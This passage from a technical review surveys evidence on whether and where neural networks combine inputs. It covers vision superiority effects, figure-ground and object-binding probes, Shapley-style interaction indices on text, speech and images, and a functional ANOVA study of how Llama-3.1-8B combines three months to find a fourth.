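A second experiment used 17 sets of more complex shapes, such as diagonal lines that become triangles when the context is added. The effect varied across layers in a similar way, but the networks matched people less closely. Of the five sets where context helps people most, only three gave consistent superiority effects in the supervised networks. Almost every network also showed a superiority effect for at least one of the five sets where context hinders people most.

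If networks assembled wholes gradually, we would expect a superiority effect for a cue as simple as proximity to appear at intermediate depth and then grow. Biscione and Bowers point out that in people such effects appear in shape-selective brain regions, before the stage that identifies objects. The way the effect varies with depth in the networks counts against human-like gradual assembly.

This result does not show that the early and middle layers failed to combine the dots, however. The values start near zero partly because Biscione and Bowers recorded activations before the nonlinear function. At the first convolutional layer, these activations are just weighted sums of pixels plus constants, so separate dots on a plain background cannot interact there in any network, trained or not. The receptive-field limit further delays interactions between distant dots.

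The negative effects in the middle layers are evidence of interactions. An effect of −0.2 means the composite distance is two thirds of the base distance, which requires an interaction vector at least one third as long as the difference between the base images. The effect changes sign near the output, but the networks may well have been combining dots for many layers by then.

The late positive effect may also arise partly because the network discards information about position. A convolutional layer records where each feature occurs, so moving a dot changes many activations and makes the base distance large. ResNet-152 averages each feature over all positions just before its output layer, which removes most of that difference. Suppose an interaction of length 1 points at right angles to the base difference. If the base distance is 10, the composite distance is about 10.05 and the effect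 is 0.002. If averaging shrinks the base distance to 1 but preserves the interaction, the effect rises to 0.17.

This explanation would also fit the results for networks with several fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the activations of the layer below. AlexNet showed superiority effects in those layers too, and VGG19 did so for some of the complex shapes. Biscione and Bowers say it is unclear why fully connected layers should differ from convolutional ones. Averaging the middle layers' activations over positions before computing the distances would help test the explanation.

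The effects were much weaker with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the activation vectors, and some superiority effects at the output became inferiority effects. Biscione and Bowers prefer Euclidean distance because later computations in a network also use the size of the activations.

### When a feature becomes readable

Other researchers have studied what each layer represents instead of how particular parts combine. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 that classifies photographs. Each feature is a direction in that layer's activation space, and its value z indicates how strongly the feature is present in an image.

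They then trained linear probes to predict z from earlier layers. A feature's complexity is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(layer l → z),

where n is the number of layers and I measures how much better a probe predicts z with the layer's activations than without them. If I ran from 0 to 1, a feature that was perfectly readable at all of ten layers would have a complexity of 0, and one that was readable only at the tenth would have a complexity of 0.9.

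Complex features therefore appear late by definition, so the informative result is which features were complex. Grass, sky, simple lines and watermarks were readable early, while ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were readable late. ResNet50 has residual connections, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output. For the 100 simplest features, these connections already carried nearly all the information after the third block. The 100 most complex features built up over many blocks.

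That gradual build-up fits the idea of stage-by-stage construction. However, the measure relies on linear probes, so it overestimates the complexity of features that the network first stores in a form the probes can't decode. The classifier also relied more on simple features than on complex ones by the end of training. Its most important features became decodable at earlier layers during training, so learning partly moved useful features towards the input.

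### Labels for 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends this kind of survey to three vision transformers: a supervised classifier, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer to rewrite its activations as sums of a few learned features. They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, using the images and patches that most activated each feature.

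Features for colours and lines were common in early layers, and features for objects and their parts were common in later ones. One early feature responded to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fell within a single patch. A feature in the sixth layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals. People found features in the middle layers hardest to interpret. Some of these responded to spatial relations, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

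The paper also traces links between features. In the supervised transformer, contrast features feed into a line detector, which feeds into curve detectors, all within the first four layers. A "freight car" feature near the output draws on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Although these look like wholes built from parts, the method estimates the importance of each link separately, from gradients, and the main analysis omits interactions between features.

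To check the links, the researchers removed the graffiti feature, along with one misleading feature for each of six other classes. Accuracy barely changed (84.9% before and 84.8% after), and the network became better at telling images of the real objects from images with only the misleading cue. So the graffiti feature influenced the answer. Testing whether it also interacts with the wheel feature would require removing the two features separately and together.

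Evidence that later features are more object-like also doesn't show that interactions between inputs grow stronger with depth. A feature that adds up fur scores from separate patches involves no interaction between patches, like the car detector that only adds up evidence from wheels and windows. But if each score takes several layers to compute, a probe can read the feature only in later layers, and a person would label it as fairly high-level. Neighbouring pixels can also interact strongly in a first-layer edge detector, even though an edge is not object-like.

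### Figure and ground

Newer work shows relations between parts more clearly because it uses properties that depend on a patch's surroundings, such as whether the patch belongs to the figure (the foreground object) or the ground (what lies behind it). *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports linear probes for this distinction at every layer of 25 vision transformers. The researchers trained the probes on photographs and tested them, without further training, on images in which random textures or colours replaced the original ones.

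Many of the probes remained accurate on these images, some with no loss. Probes on untrained networks did much worse than probes on trained ones, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. On photographs, accuracy rose over the first few layers, typically peaked around the middle, and in some models fell later. Probes on early layers gave useful predictions for photographs but performed near chance on the controlled images, which suggests that they relied on superficial cues. For shapes that differ only in convexity or in having parallel edges, some models did best at later layers.

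With random textures, a patch inside a region contains almost no information about whether it is figure or ground, so the network must get that information from other patches. This is stronger evidence that the network combines patches than a label such as "dog's nose" is. It does not show an interaction, however, because a single patch on the boundary may show which way the outline curves, and a network could add up such clues.

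The depth at which the peak appears also depends on the readout. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) tested BEiT, a transformer that fills in missing patches. They hid the notch of a dart-shaped figure, so that the network could either restore the notch or complete a triangle. They translated each layer's activations directly into scores for the possible fillings, and found no clear preference until the last layer, where the triangle scored higher. But scaling one attention head in the first layer down to 0.3 of its normal strength moved the prediction towards the notch, so that head influenced a preference that the readout showed only in the last layer.

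Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether two patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best layer varied widely between models:

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised transformer | 84.2% | 0.39 |
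| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| Masked autoencoder | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Their best probe multiplies the activations of the two patches. It outperformed linear probes, which they take as a sign that the network encodes the relation in a quadratic form. But a sum of separate scores for each patch can't express "same object", even if each patch simply carries a label for its object. The probe does the multiplying, so its success doesn't show that the layer itself contains an interaction. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) adds that the signal weakens with distance between patches, apart from a smaller component that follows object class, so much of the signal reflects local coherence.

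Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) come closer to identifying a mechanism in *I Walk the Line*. They found attention heads that attend most strongly between neighbouring patches when a contour continues smoothly from one to the other, and less strongly as the contours become misaligned. The strength of attention therefore depends on both patches together. Removing these heads' contribution hurt the performance of object-binding probes more on intact objects than on scrambled ones.

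### The same patches in a new order

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of images, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces in different orders. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scores a point only if it recognises both images. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

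A network that adds up evidence from the pieces regardless of their position must give both images the same answer. BagNets, which are convolutional networks with small receptive fields, scored only 1% to 6%. ResNet50 scored 17%, a supervised vision transformer 24%, DINOv2 61%, and SigLIP 78%. SigLIP learns from images and captions. It is about as accurate as the supervised transformer on ordinary photographs, so the gap between their scores here seems to come from training. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) also reports that training self-supervised models further on classification makes them less sensitive to global structure.

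Doshi and colleagues also compared the images' activations layer by layer. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained with captions, early layers gave similar activations to images made of the same pieces. Just past the middle layers, activations for images of the same category began to grow similar, and by the end shared pieces no longer affected the similarity. This shift did not occur in ResNet50. The contrast suggests that the late and limited effects found in 2022 do not carry over to newer models, although the two tests measure different things.

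A high score doesn't prove that pieces interact, since a network could add up evidence that depends on each piece's position. Doshi and colleagues tested where communication between patches matters by restricting attention at different depths in DINOv2. When patches could attend only to others within one or two patches, the anagram score fell sharply if the restriction was applied in the middle layers, but much less if it was applied in early or late ones. When patches could attend only to those further away, the score hardly changed. The model thus relies on long-range attention in its middle layers to recognise these arrangements. Limiting attention to nearby patches blocks all long-range attention at once, so it doesn't show which parts interact or how strongly.

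## Whether interaction scores follow known structure in language, speech and images

A curve of interaction scores over layers is worth interpreting only if the scores are high where a network combines inputs. Researchers have checked this by comparing scores with known structure, such as the grammar of a sentence, the sounds in a recording or the rules of an artificial language. Most of these tests use the Shapley–Taylor interaction index or a similar index.

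### The Shapley–Taylor index

The interaction between two inputs usually depends on which other inputs are present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, handle this by averaging over contexts. Suppose we add the inputs one at a time in random order. Let T be the set of inputs that come before both i and j, and let Δ(i, j, T) again be the interaction of i and j with T also present. The index is the average of Δ over all orders, which for n inputs equals

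(2/n) Σ Δ(i, j, T) / C(n − 1, |T|).

The sum runs over every set T that excludes i and j, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1.

In the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each input is 0 or 1, Δ for inputs 1 and 2 is 0 when input 3 is absent and c when it is present. The formula gives these contexts weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the pair's score is c/3. The other two pairs also get c/3, and each single effect is 1, so the total is 3 + c, the full output. In general, the index splits the dividend of each larger group equally among the pairs in it.

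The index also gives more weight to heavily masked inputs. In a text of 20 tokens, about 71% of the weight goes to contexts with fewer than half of the 18 other tokens. The context with all 18 gets about 0.5%.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the index on a convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In a sentence saying that fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation made up 78% of the total change in the score. In a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "A" and "crisp" made up 48%. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review, and that "A" marks the start. So a high interaction score can reflect a pattern in the network that has little to do with how the words combine in English.

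### From one number to a vector

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) calculate the interaction for each entry of the output separately. They then divide the length of the resulting vector by the length of the output vector for the unmasked input. For example, if two entries have interactions of 0.03 and −0.04 and the rest have none, the vector has length 0.05. If the unmasked output has length 0.5, the score is 0.1. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, so they estimate the averages by sampling.

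A length has no sign, so this version cannot distinguish two words that are informative only together from two that are redundant. Converting logits to probabilities makes different sentences easier to compare, but it can also create interactions, as can taking the log-odds of a probe with more than two classes. If the only two possible next tokens are equally likely without either of two context words, and each word adds 2 to the logit of the first token, the probability of that token is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. This gives an interaction of −0.28 between the words, even though their effects on the logit simply add.

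### Distance, grammar and idioms

Singhvi and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, on Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens each. GPT-2 is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT is a masked model, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides.

Scores fell clearly in both as the two tokens moved further apart and as the pair moved further from the token being predicted. Ignoring position could therefore make an effect of closeness look like an effect of grammar, so Singhvi and colleagues hold both distances fixed in their other tests on text.

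Syntactic distance is the number of links between two words in a dependency parse, a tree that connects each word to the one it depends on. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", "keys" and "are" are four positions apart but directly linked. In GPT-2, every statistically significant correlation between syntactic distance and the interaction score was negative, so words closer together in the tree tended to interact more. In BERT, some correlations were negative and others positive.

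In GPT-2, the correlation between syntactic distance and interaction scores is consistently negative but weak, ranging from −0.05 to −0.09, though Singhvi and colleagues call it strong. Even at −0.09, syntactic distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking of the scores.

The comparison between the two models is also fragile. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, reported the opposite result, with syntax mattering more in BERT than in GPT-2. Both versions used the same models and text collection and controlled for the same distances, but the preprint kept 50 tokens per sentence instead of 20, which may partly explain the difference.

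The result for idioms is more convincing. The published study compares strong and weak multiword expressions. The meaning of a strong expression, such as "close call", does not follow from its separate words, while the words in a weak one, such as "near miss", keep their usual meanings. In both models, tokens in either kind of expression interacted more than other pairs of tokens at the same distances, and tokens in strong expressions interacted the most. Words in weak expressions also tend to occur together, so co-occurrence alone doesn't easily explain the difference between strong and weak expressions.

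In one counterexample from the preprint, pieces of the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens did on average in a multilingual masked model, in English, German and Turkish. Pieces of a word surely combine to give its meaning, so a score that tracked composition should be high here. The preprint suggests that the score is low because the model can guess a missing piece from its context. This explanation holds only if the model can still guess the pieces when both are missing. If it could recover each piece only from the other, masking both would do far more damage than the effects of masking each one alone would suggest, and the score would be high.

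### Speech sounds

Phonetics suggests a more specific prediction, that a speech recognition model should combine neighbouring stretches of sound more at the boundary between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. The mouth starts moving towards the next sound while still producing the current one, so a vowel's sound depends heavily on the consonants around it, while consonants are easier to identify in isolation.

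Singhvi and colleagues tested this in speech, using Wav2Vec 2.0 and 198 recordings totaling about 20 minutes. They masked stretches of audio with silence and measured interactions only between consecutive stretches, so distance can't explain the results. Interactions were significantly stronger at consonant–vowel boundaries. They also tended to be stronger around consonants that resemble vowels, such as the first sound of "universe", than around consonants that briefly block the air, such as "p".

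Some individual consonants don't fit the pattern, and the exact moment when one sound becomes another depends partly on how it is defined. Still, this is perhaps the best evidence in the study that the index follows real structure, because the prediction came from phonetics rather than from earlier interaction scores.

### Pixels at object boundaries

The image experiment appears only in the preprint. It used vision transformers on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and masked single pixels instead of patches. Pixels on or near the edge of an object had weaker interactions with their neighbours than pixels well inside the object. Of the pixels near it, an edge pixel interacted most with those belonging to the object. At larger distances, all interactions weakened and this difference disappeared.

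The result at edges is the opposite of what one might expect, since an edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that a changed pixel near an edge looks like a compression artefact and leaves the meaning of the region intact, whereas a changed pixel inside an object stands out. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, so the experiment is weak support for the index.

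They also show how masking can create an interaction. In one photograph of a skunk, turning either of two pixels black changed the prediction to "mouse", but turning both black changed it back to "skunk". They think a single black pixel in the fur looked like an eye.

All of these scores, for text, speech and images, come from the network's final output. Singhvi and colleagues measured nothing at intermediate layers and left interactions between internal features to future work. Their study therefore helps to validate the score but doesn't show whether interactions grow stronger in deeper layers.

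### Networks trained on known rules

Nobody knows exactly which words a language model should combine, so when interaction scores match grammar poorly, the scores could be wrong or the model may not be following grammar. To separate these possibilities, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks on artificial languages until they distinguished valid from corrupted strings with 100% accuracy (*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*). A network can hardly do this without using the language's rules, so a good method should find the pairs of symbols that those rules connect.

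In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical. In another, round and square brackets must be properly nested, and the third consists of palindromes. The main results are for a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time, and transformers gave similar results. For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked all the others by their interaction with it and recorded the correct partner's rank. A score of 1 means the partner always ranked first, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

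They compared seven methods, including the Shapley–Taylor index and the older Shapley interaction index, which weights contexts differently. Group Ablation measures the total effect of removing two inputs, including the effect of each input alone. Archipelago keeps only the chosen inputs and masks the rest. The other three use second derivatives of the output. The most elaborate of these, Integrated Hessians, accumulates the derivatives along a path from the neutral input to the actual one.

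The neutral value mattered at least as much as the method. The table gives results for the bracket language and for a later test on English:

| Method | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: sampled to fit the rest | English: zeros | English: padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
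| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | not tested | 0.577 | 0.516 |

With zeros as the neutral value, the Shapley–Taylor index did little better than chance on brackets, although the network had learned the rule. Replacing each masked bracket with the other type made the index almost perfect. To see why, suppose the network outputs 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one, and take the string "([])". Changing one bracket makes the string invalid, but changing both brackets in a matching pair keeps it valid, so their interaction with everything else present is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Changing both opening brackets leaves the string invalid, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

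That replacement requires knowing the rule in advance. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining symbols worked nearly as well, but is much harder for natural language. On palindromes, the Shapley–Taylor index scored 0.472 when Jumelet and Zuidema used zeros as replacements and 0.999 when they averaged over neutral values taken from valid strings.

Archipelago did poorly on brackets with every neutral value tested, and Integrated Hessians never reached a perfect score on them. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) describes a flaw in Integrated Hessians that may contribute to its imperfect scores. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂², the method assigns only 4/9 of the interaction term to the pair and the rest to the single inputs, while the Shapley–Taylor index assigns all of it to the pair.

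For the test on English, Jumelet and Zuidema used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. For each word, they ranked the other words by interaction score and checked how high the word it depends on in the parse came. Zeros, which had worked poorly on brackets, gave some of the best results on English. Success on an artificial language therefore did not show which settings to trust on a real one. They call this the Attribution Generalisation problem, though they note that the model may rely on dependency structure less than expected.

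*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) builds known interactions into a natural-language task. Its Portuguese training data contain invented tokens that determine a user's intent alone, interchangeably or only together. The pairwise Shapley interaction index identified these relations with an average F1 score of 0.901, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.300 for a method based on a Bayesian decomposition. The tokens meant to work only together also had some effect alone, so the network did not learn a pure AND. Each shifted the log-odds by a median of 2.4 alone, compared with about 17 for their joint term.

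### When two indices disagree

Fixing the network, the input and the neutral value still leaves a choice of index. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) proposes scores for single inputs and pairs whose sums approximate the network's output on every subset of the inputs as closely as possible, and match it exactly for the full and the fully masked input. The resulting pair score is again an average of Δ over contexts, but it gives most weight to contexts with about half of the other inputs present.

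The Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices can give very different scores for the same function. A majority vote of three inputs outputs 1 if at least two are present. For any pair, Δ is 1 without the third input and −1 with it. The Shapley–Taylor index weights these values by 2/3 and 1/3, so each pair gets 1/3 and each single input gets 0. Faith-Shap weights them equally, so each pair gets 0 and each single input gets 1/3. The scores can also differ in sign. In an example with eleven inputs from Tsai and colleagues, every pair has a Shapley–Taylor score of 0.1 and a Faith-Shap score of −0.091.

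They then applied both indices to a BERT model that judges film reviews. One review calls a film poor and adds that "The only good element is that it doesn't take itself seriously". The table ranks word pairs by absolute score:

| Word pair | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| only, good | 1st (−0.243) | 1st (−0.450) |
| poor, only | 2nd (0.206) | 7th (0.150) |
| poor, respects | 3rd (−0.173) | 8th (−0.149) |
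| poor, good | 4th (0.122) | below 15th |
| effect, good | below 7th | 2nd (−0.182) |

The two indices agreed on the strongest pair, such as "never forgot" or "blown away", in all five reviews that Tsai and colleagues present in detail. They conclude that the indices capture similar interactions. That is fair for the top pair, but agreement drops quickly for lower-ranked pairs. The older Shapley interaction index did not always agree with them even on the top pair. In a review that begins "Truly appalling waste of space", it ranked "tried" and "watch" above "appalling" and "waste".

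Some of this disagreement may be estimation error. Tsai and colleagues estimated the two indices from samples by different methods, and the method for Faith-Shap pushes small scores towards zero. They also report two Faith-Shap scores for "only good" in the same review, −0.375 and −0.243. A difference that large could reorder most of the pairs in the table.

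## How a language model combines three months to find a fourth

Singhvi and colleagues measured interactions only at a model's output, on sentences for which nobody knows exactly how the words should combine. Arora and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring interactions after every layer of a language model, on a task whose answer follows from simple arithmetic.

### From prompt to answer

One of their prompts tells John that a conference takes place between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same time as between May 13 and a date the model has to complete. March is two months after January, so the next word should be July, two months after May. If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, numbered from 1 to 12, the interval is B − A and the answer is

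D = C + (B − A),

with 12 added or subtracted where necessary to stay within the year. For October, January and March, the interval is 1 − 10 = −9, which becomes 3, and the answer is June.

The interval is not given in the prompt, so the model has to infer it. The answer also depends on all three months. If A and B are fixed at January and March, the answer can still be any month, depending on C.

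The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. When the three months differ, the model's top prediction is correct for 62.2% of the prompts, and the correct month is among its top three for 85.4%. Three months picked at random would include the correct one 25% of the time. Arora and colleagues mostly report top-3 accuracy because it depends less on the length of the interval.

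The experiment covers all 1,728 combinations of months in ten variants of the prompt, which differ in the name, the day of the month and the word for the event (conference, meeting, forum or summit). Every variant has the same number of tokens, so the months are always in the same positions.

### Splitting the last token's activation

The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token, so this is the vector that Arora and colleagues record after each layer. For each prompt variant, functional ANOVA splits it into eight vectors that add up to it exactly:

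activation = mean + A + B + C + AB + BC + CA + ABC.

The AB term for January and March is the average activation over the twelve prompts with January as A and March as B, minus the overall mean, the effect of January as A and the effect of March as B. The ABC term for January, March and May is the activation on that one prompt minus the other seven vectors.

Anything that depends only on the interval must be in the AB term. Averaging over B with A fixed at January gives all twelve intervals equal weight, and the result is the same for any other value of A, so the interval can't contribute to the single effects. For the same reason, anything that depends only on the answer must be in the ABC term. A model that writes the correct answer into this vector will therefore show a three-way interaction there, however it found the answer.

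### Energy fraction and mode fraction

Activations grow with depth, mainly because their mean grows, so raw interaction strength is a poor guide to how interactions change with depth. Each layer of Llama also rescales the activation vector before using it, so an interaction of a given length has less influence when that vector is longer.

Arora and colleagues instead define the energy fraction of a term as its average squared length divided by the average squared length of the activation after subtracting the mean. The fractions of the seven terms other than the mean add up to 1, so the energy fraction is the interaction share calculated separately for each group of months. A term's energy fraction can fall even when the model isn't removing that interaction. If the AB term accounts for 2 units out of 10 and the model then adds 10 units of three-way interaction, the AB term's fraction falls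 from 20% to 10% although the term hasn't changed.

The mode fraction measures how much of a term depends only on the relevant quantity. For the AB term, we can sort the 144 ordered pairs of months by interval and average the vectors within each group of twelve. The mode fraction is the average squared length of these group averages divided by that of the original vectors. It is 1 if all pairs with the same interval have the same vector. We group the vectors by C − B for the BC term, by A − C for the CA term, and by the answer for the ABC term. Arora and colleagues define the measure through a Fourier transform and prove that the two definitions are equivalent.

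A term with no organisation would have an expected mode fraction of 0.09 for pairs and 0.008 for triples. Each term averages to zero over any of its months, so a pairwise term can vary in 11 × 11 = 121 independent ways, only 11 of which depend on the interval alone. A three-way term can vary in 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 independent ways, and again only 11 depend on the answer alone. A mode fraction of 0.3 would therefore be about three times the chance level for a pair and 36 times the chance level for a triple.

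### The handover at layers 17 and 18

In Llama-3.1-8B, all three pairwise terms become well organised by their differences well before the answer appears. The AB term's energy fraction peaks at layer 15 and starts to decline around layers 17 and 18, where the ABC term's energy fraction rises steeply. The ABC term has little organisation until those layers, where its mode fraction jumps as the term begins to follow the answer.

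Interactions therefore grow in order with depth here, from pairs to triples, but they don't all grow as a share of the variation. The pairwise interaction that matters most for the task becomes a smaller part of the variation just as the three-way interaction becomes dominant. We would expect this if the model first worked out the interval and then added it to C, but two separate processes that happened to finish at different depths would produce the same curves.

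To find out which interactions the model relies on, Arora and colleagues changed the last token's activation after one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run normally:

| Change to the activation | Layers 15 to 17 | From layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the AB term | Largest drop in accuracy | Smaller drop |
| Remove the ABC term | Little effect | Sharp drop |
| Remove the BC or CA term | Little effect | Little effect |
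| Keep only the mean and the AB term | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 | Sharp drop |
| Keep only the mean and the ABC term | No better than the mean alone | Higher accuracy than the unmodified model |
| Shift the AB term to another interval | Answer shifts accordingly | Effect weakens |
| Shift the ABC term to another answer | Little effect | Answer shifts accordingly |

Keeping only the mean and the AB term at layer 15 removes everything about C from the last token, but the model still answers as well as before. C's own position is unchanged, so attention in later layers can still copy the month from there. A couple of layers later, the same edit makes the model's answers worse. This suggests that the relation between A and B reaches the last token by about layer 15, and that the model combines it with C by about layer 18.

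The shifts test whether the model uses the interval itself or some other information about A and B. Suppose the prompt contains January, March and May, and the experimenters want the model to behave as if the interval were six months instead of two. They average the AB term over all pairs six months apart, subtract its average over all pairs two months apart, and add the resulting vector to the activation. The target answer then changes from July to November. Because the same vector works for many pairs of months, the later layers must be responding to the interval. Arora and colleagues also prove that this vector equals the difference between the average activations for the two intervals, so one could find it without functional ANOVA.

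They then tested whether the two interactions are stages of one computation. They removed the AB term at layer 15, let the model continue, and split the activation again at every later layer. The ABC term no longer rose at layer 18. It regained some organisation in later layers, but its energy fraction stayed far below normal. This shows that the three-way interaction depends on the earlier pairwise one, so it is much stronger evidence of stage-by-stage construction than a curve that rises with depth. Removing the CA term at the same layer and tracking the ABC term would help control for damage that any removal might cause.

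*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry about such damage. It shows that common interventions often create activations unlike any that the network produces on its own. Some of these are harmless, but others can activate pathways that are normally idle, and even produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. A vector made of only the mean and one interaction term is unlikely to occur naturally. But removing the BC or CA term is also artificial, and it barely affects accuracy. The shifts probably stay closer to natural activations, and they give the same timing.

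The model did better with only the mean and the ABC term than with its full activation, which Arora and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the other terms interfere with the computation in the last few layers. A single effect might, for example, favour certain months whatever the interval, such as the month right after C. Removing the other terms isn't a practical way to improve the model, because calculating the ABC term for one prompt requires running the model on all the other prompts.

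### Organised but unused

The model could also have used the CA term, because the answer equals B + (C − A). It could have computed that May is four months after January and then added four months to March. The CA term depends strongly on this difference, but removing it hardly changes the model's accuracy at any layer, so the model seems to compare A with B instead. The AB term remains well organised in the late layers, but the model depends on it much less there, so an interaction that is essential at one depth can have little effect at another.

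The unused terms are also smaller, however. For one prompt variant, Arora and colleagues report the average length of each term's vectors at layer 15, grouped by the difference between the two months (B − A, C − B or A − C). The last column averages the eleven non-zero differences:

| Term | Same month | Difference of 1 | Difference of 6 | Average for different months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
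| BC | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CA | 6.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Removing the CA term thus changes the activation about half as much as removing the AB term. Removing a random vector of the same length as the AB term would help separate the effect of size from the effect of content. The main results leave out prompts that repeat a month because, as the table also shows, these prompts produce unusually long vectors, which would inflate the mode fraction.

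The model may develop organised pairwise terms even when the task doesn't require them. Arora and colleagues ran three control prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. The first keeps the original wording but replaces the months with fruits. The second mentions three months but asks only for the month after C, and the third lists three talks and asks for the month of the second talk. In the two controls with months, the pairwise terms could still be highly organised by the differences between months, although their energy fractions were small. Arora and colleagues conclude that this organisation can arise simply because months appear together in a prompt.

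They relate this to a finding about how models represent individual months. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. The paper proves that, in simple word-embedding models, this regularity alone arranges the months in a circle. The months still form a circle when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

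A circle of individual months is not yet an interaction, but it can easily lead to one. If the model places month A at angle a and month B at angle b, multiplying the two vectors together gives

cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b = cos(a − b),

which depends only on the interval. Attention multiplies vectors in a similar way, so it could produce a well-organised pairwise term whether or not the task needs it.

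In contrast, the ABC term had almost no energy or organisation in any of the controls. The month after C depends only on C, and the month of the second talk only on B, so neither answer requires a three-way interaction. The control prompts with months pass through the same 32 layers as the main task, and nonlinear steps accumulate in the same way, but no sizeable three-way interaction develops. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain why the three-way interaction grows in the main experiment.

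Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a similar gap between what a network represents and what it uses in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers to match nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the activations, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by about 1 point.

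However, their further tests indicate that the attention mechanism does use depth and distance to determine where to attend. We should also be careful about calling the BC and CA terms unused, because the experiments show only that the model doesn't need them at the last token. It may use the same relations at other positions. Both studies support the advice in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) to remove or change information before concluding that a network relies on it.

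### The addition at layer 18

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of Llama-3.1-8B, points to the same layers and identifies some of the neurons involved. The model has to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. The prompt states the interval, so the model only has to add it.

The researchers located small parts of the activation that represent the starting month, the interval and the answer, and checked each by copying it from one prompt into another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. The interval reaches the last token at layer 15. Copying either the starting month or the interval works more than 95% of the time when done just before the small network in layer 18 that processes each position separately. After that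 network, copying the starting month works far less often, and copying the answer works almost every time.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that network. On ordinary sums, switching them off reduces accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the network reduces it only to 86%. Each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the activation. In about 17 of the 28, one number depends on the starting point and the other on the interval when the model does the calendar and clock tasks. Multiplying them directly creates an interaction between the two. If the interval comes from an interaction between A and B, multiplying it by something that depends on C gives a three-way interaction. That would explain why the ABC term appears at layer 18, although Arora and colleagues did not examine individual neurons and describe the connection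 only as possible.

Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February. The neurons don't appear to count around a twelve-month circle. When the researchers copied the activation from a month prompt into an ordinary sum, the model distinguished 9 from 21, even though both correspond to September. They found no circular arrangement of the answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

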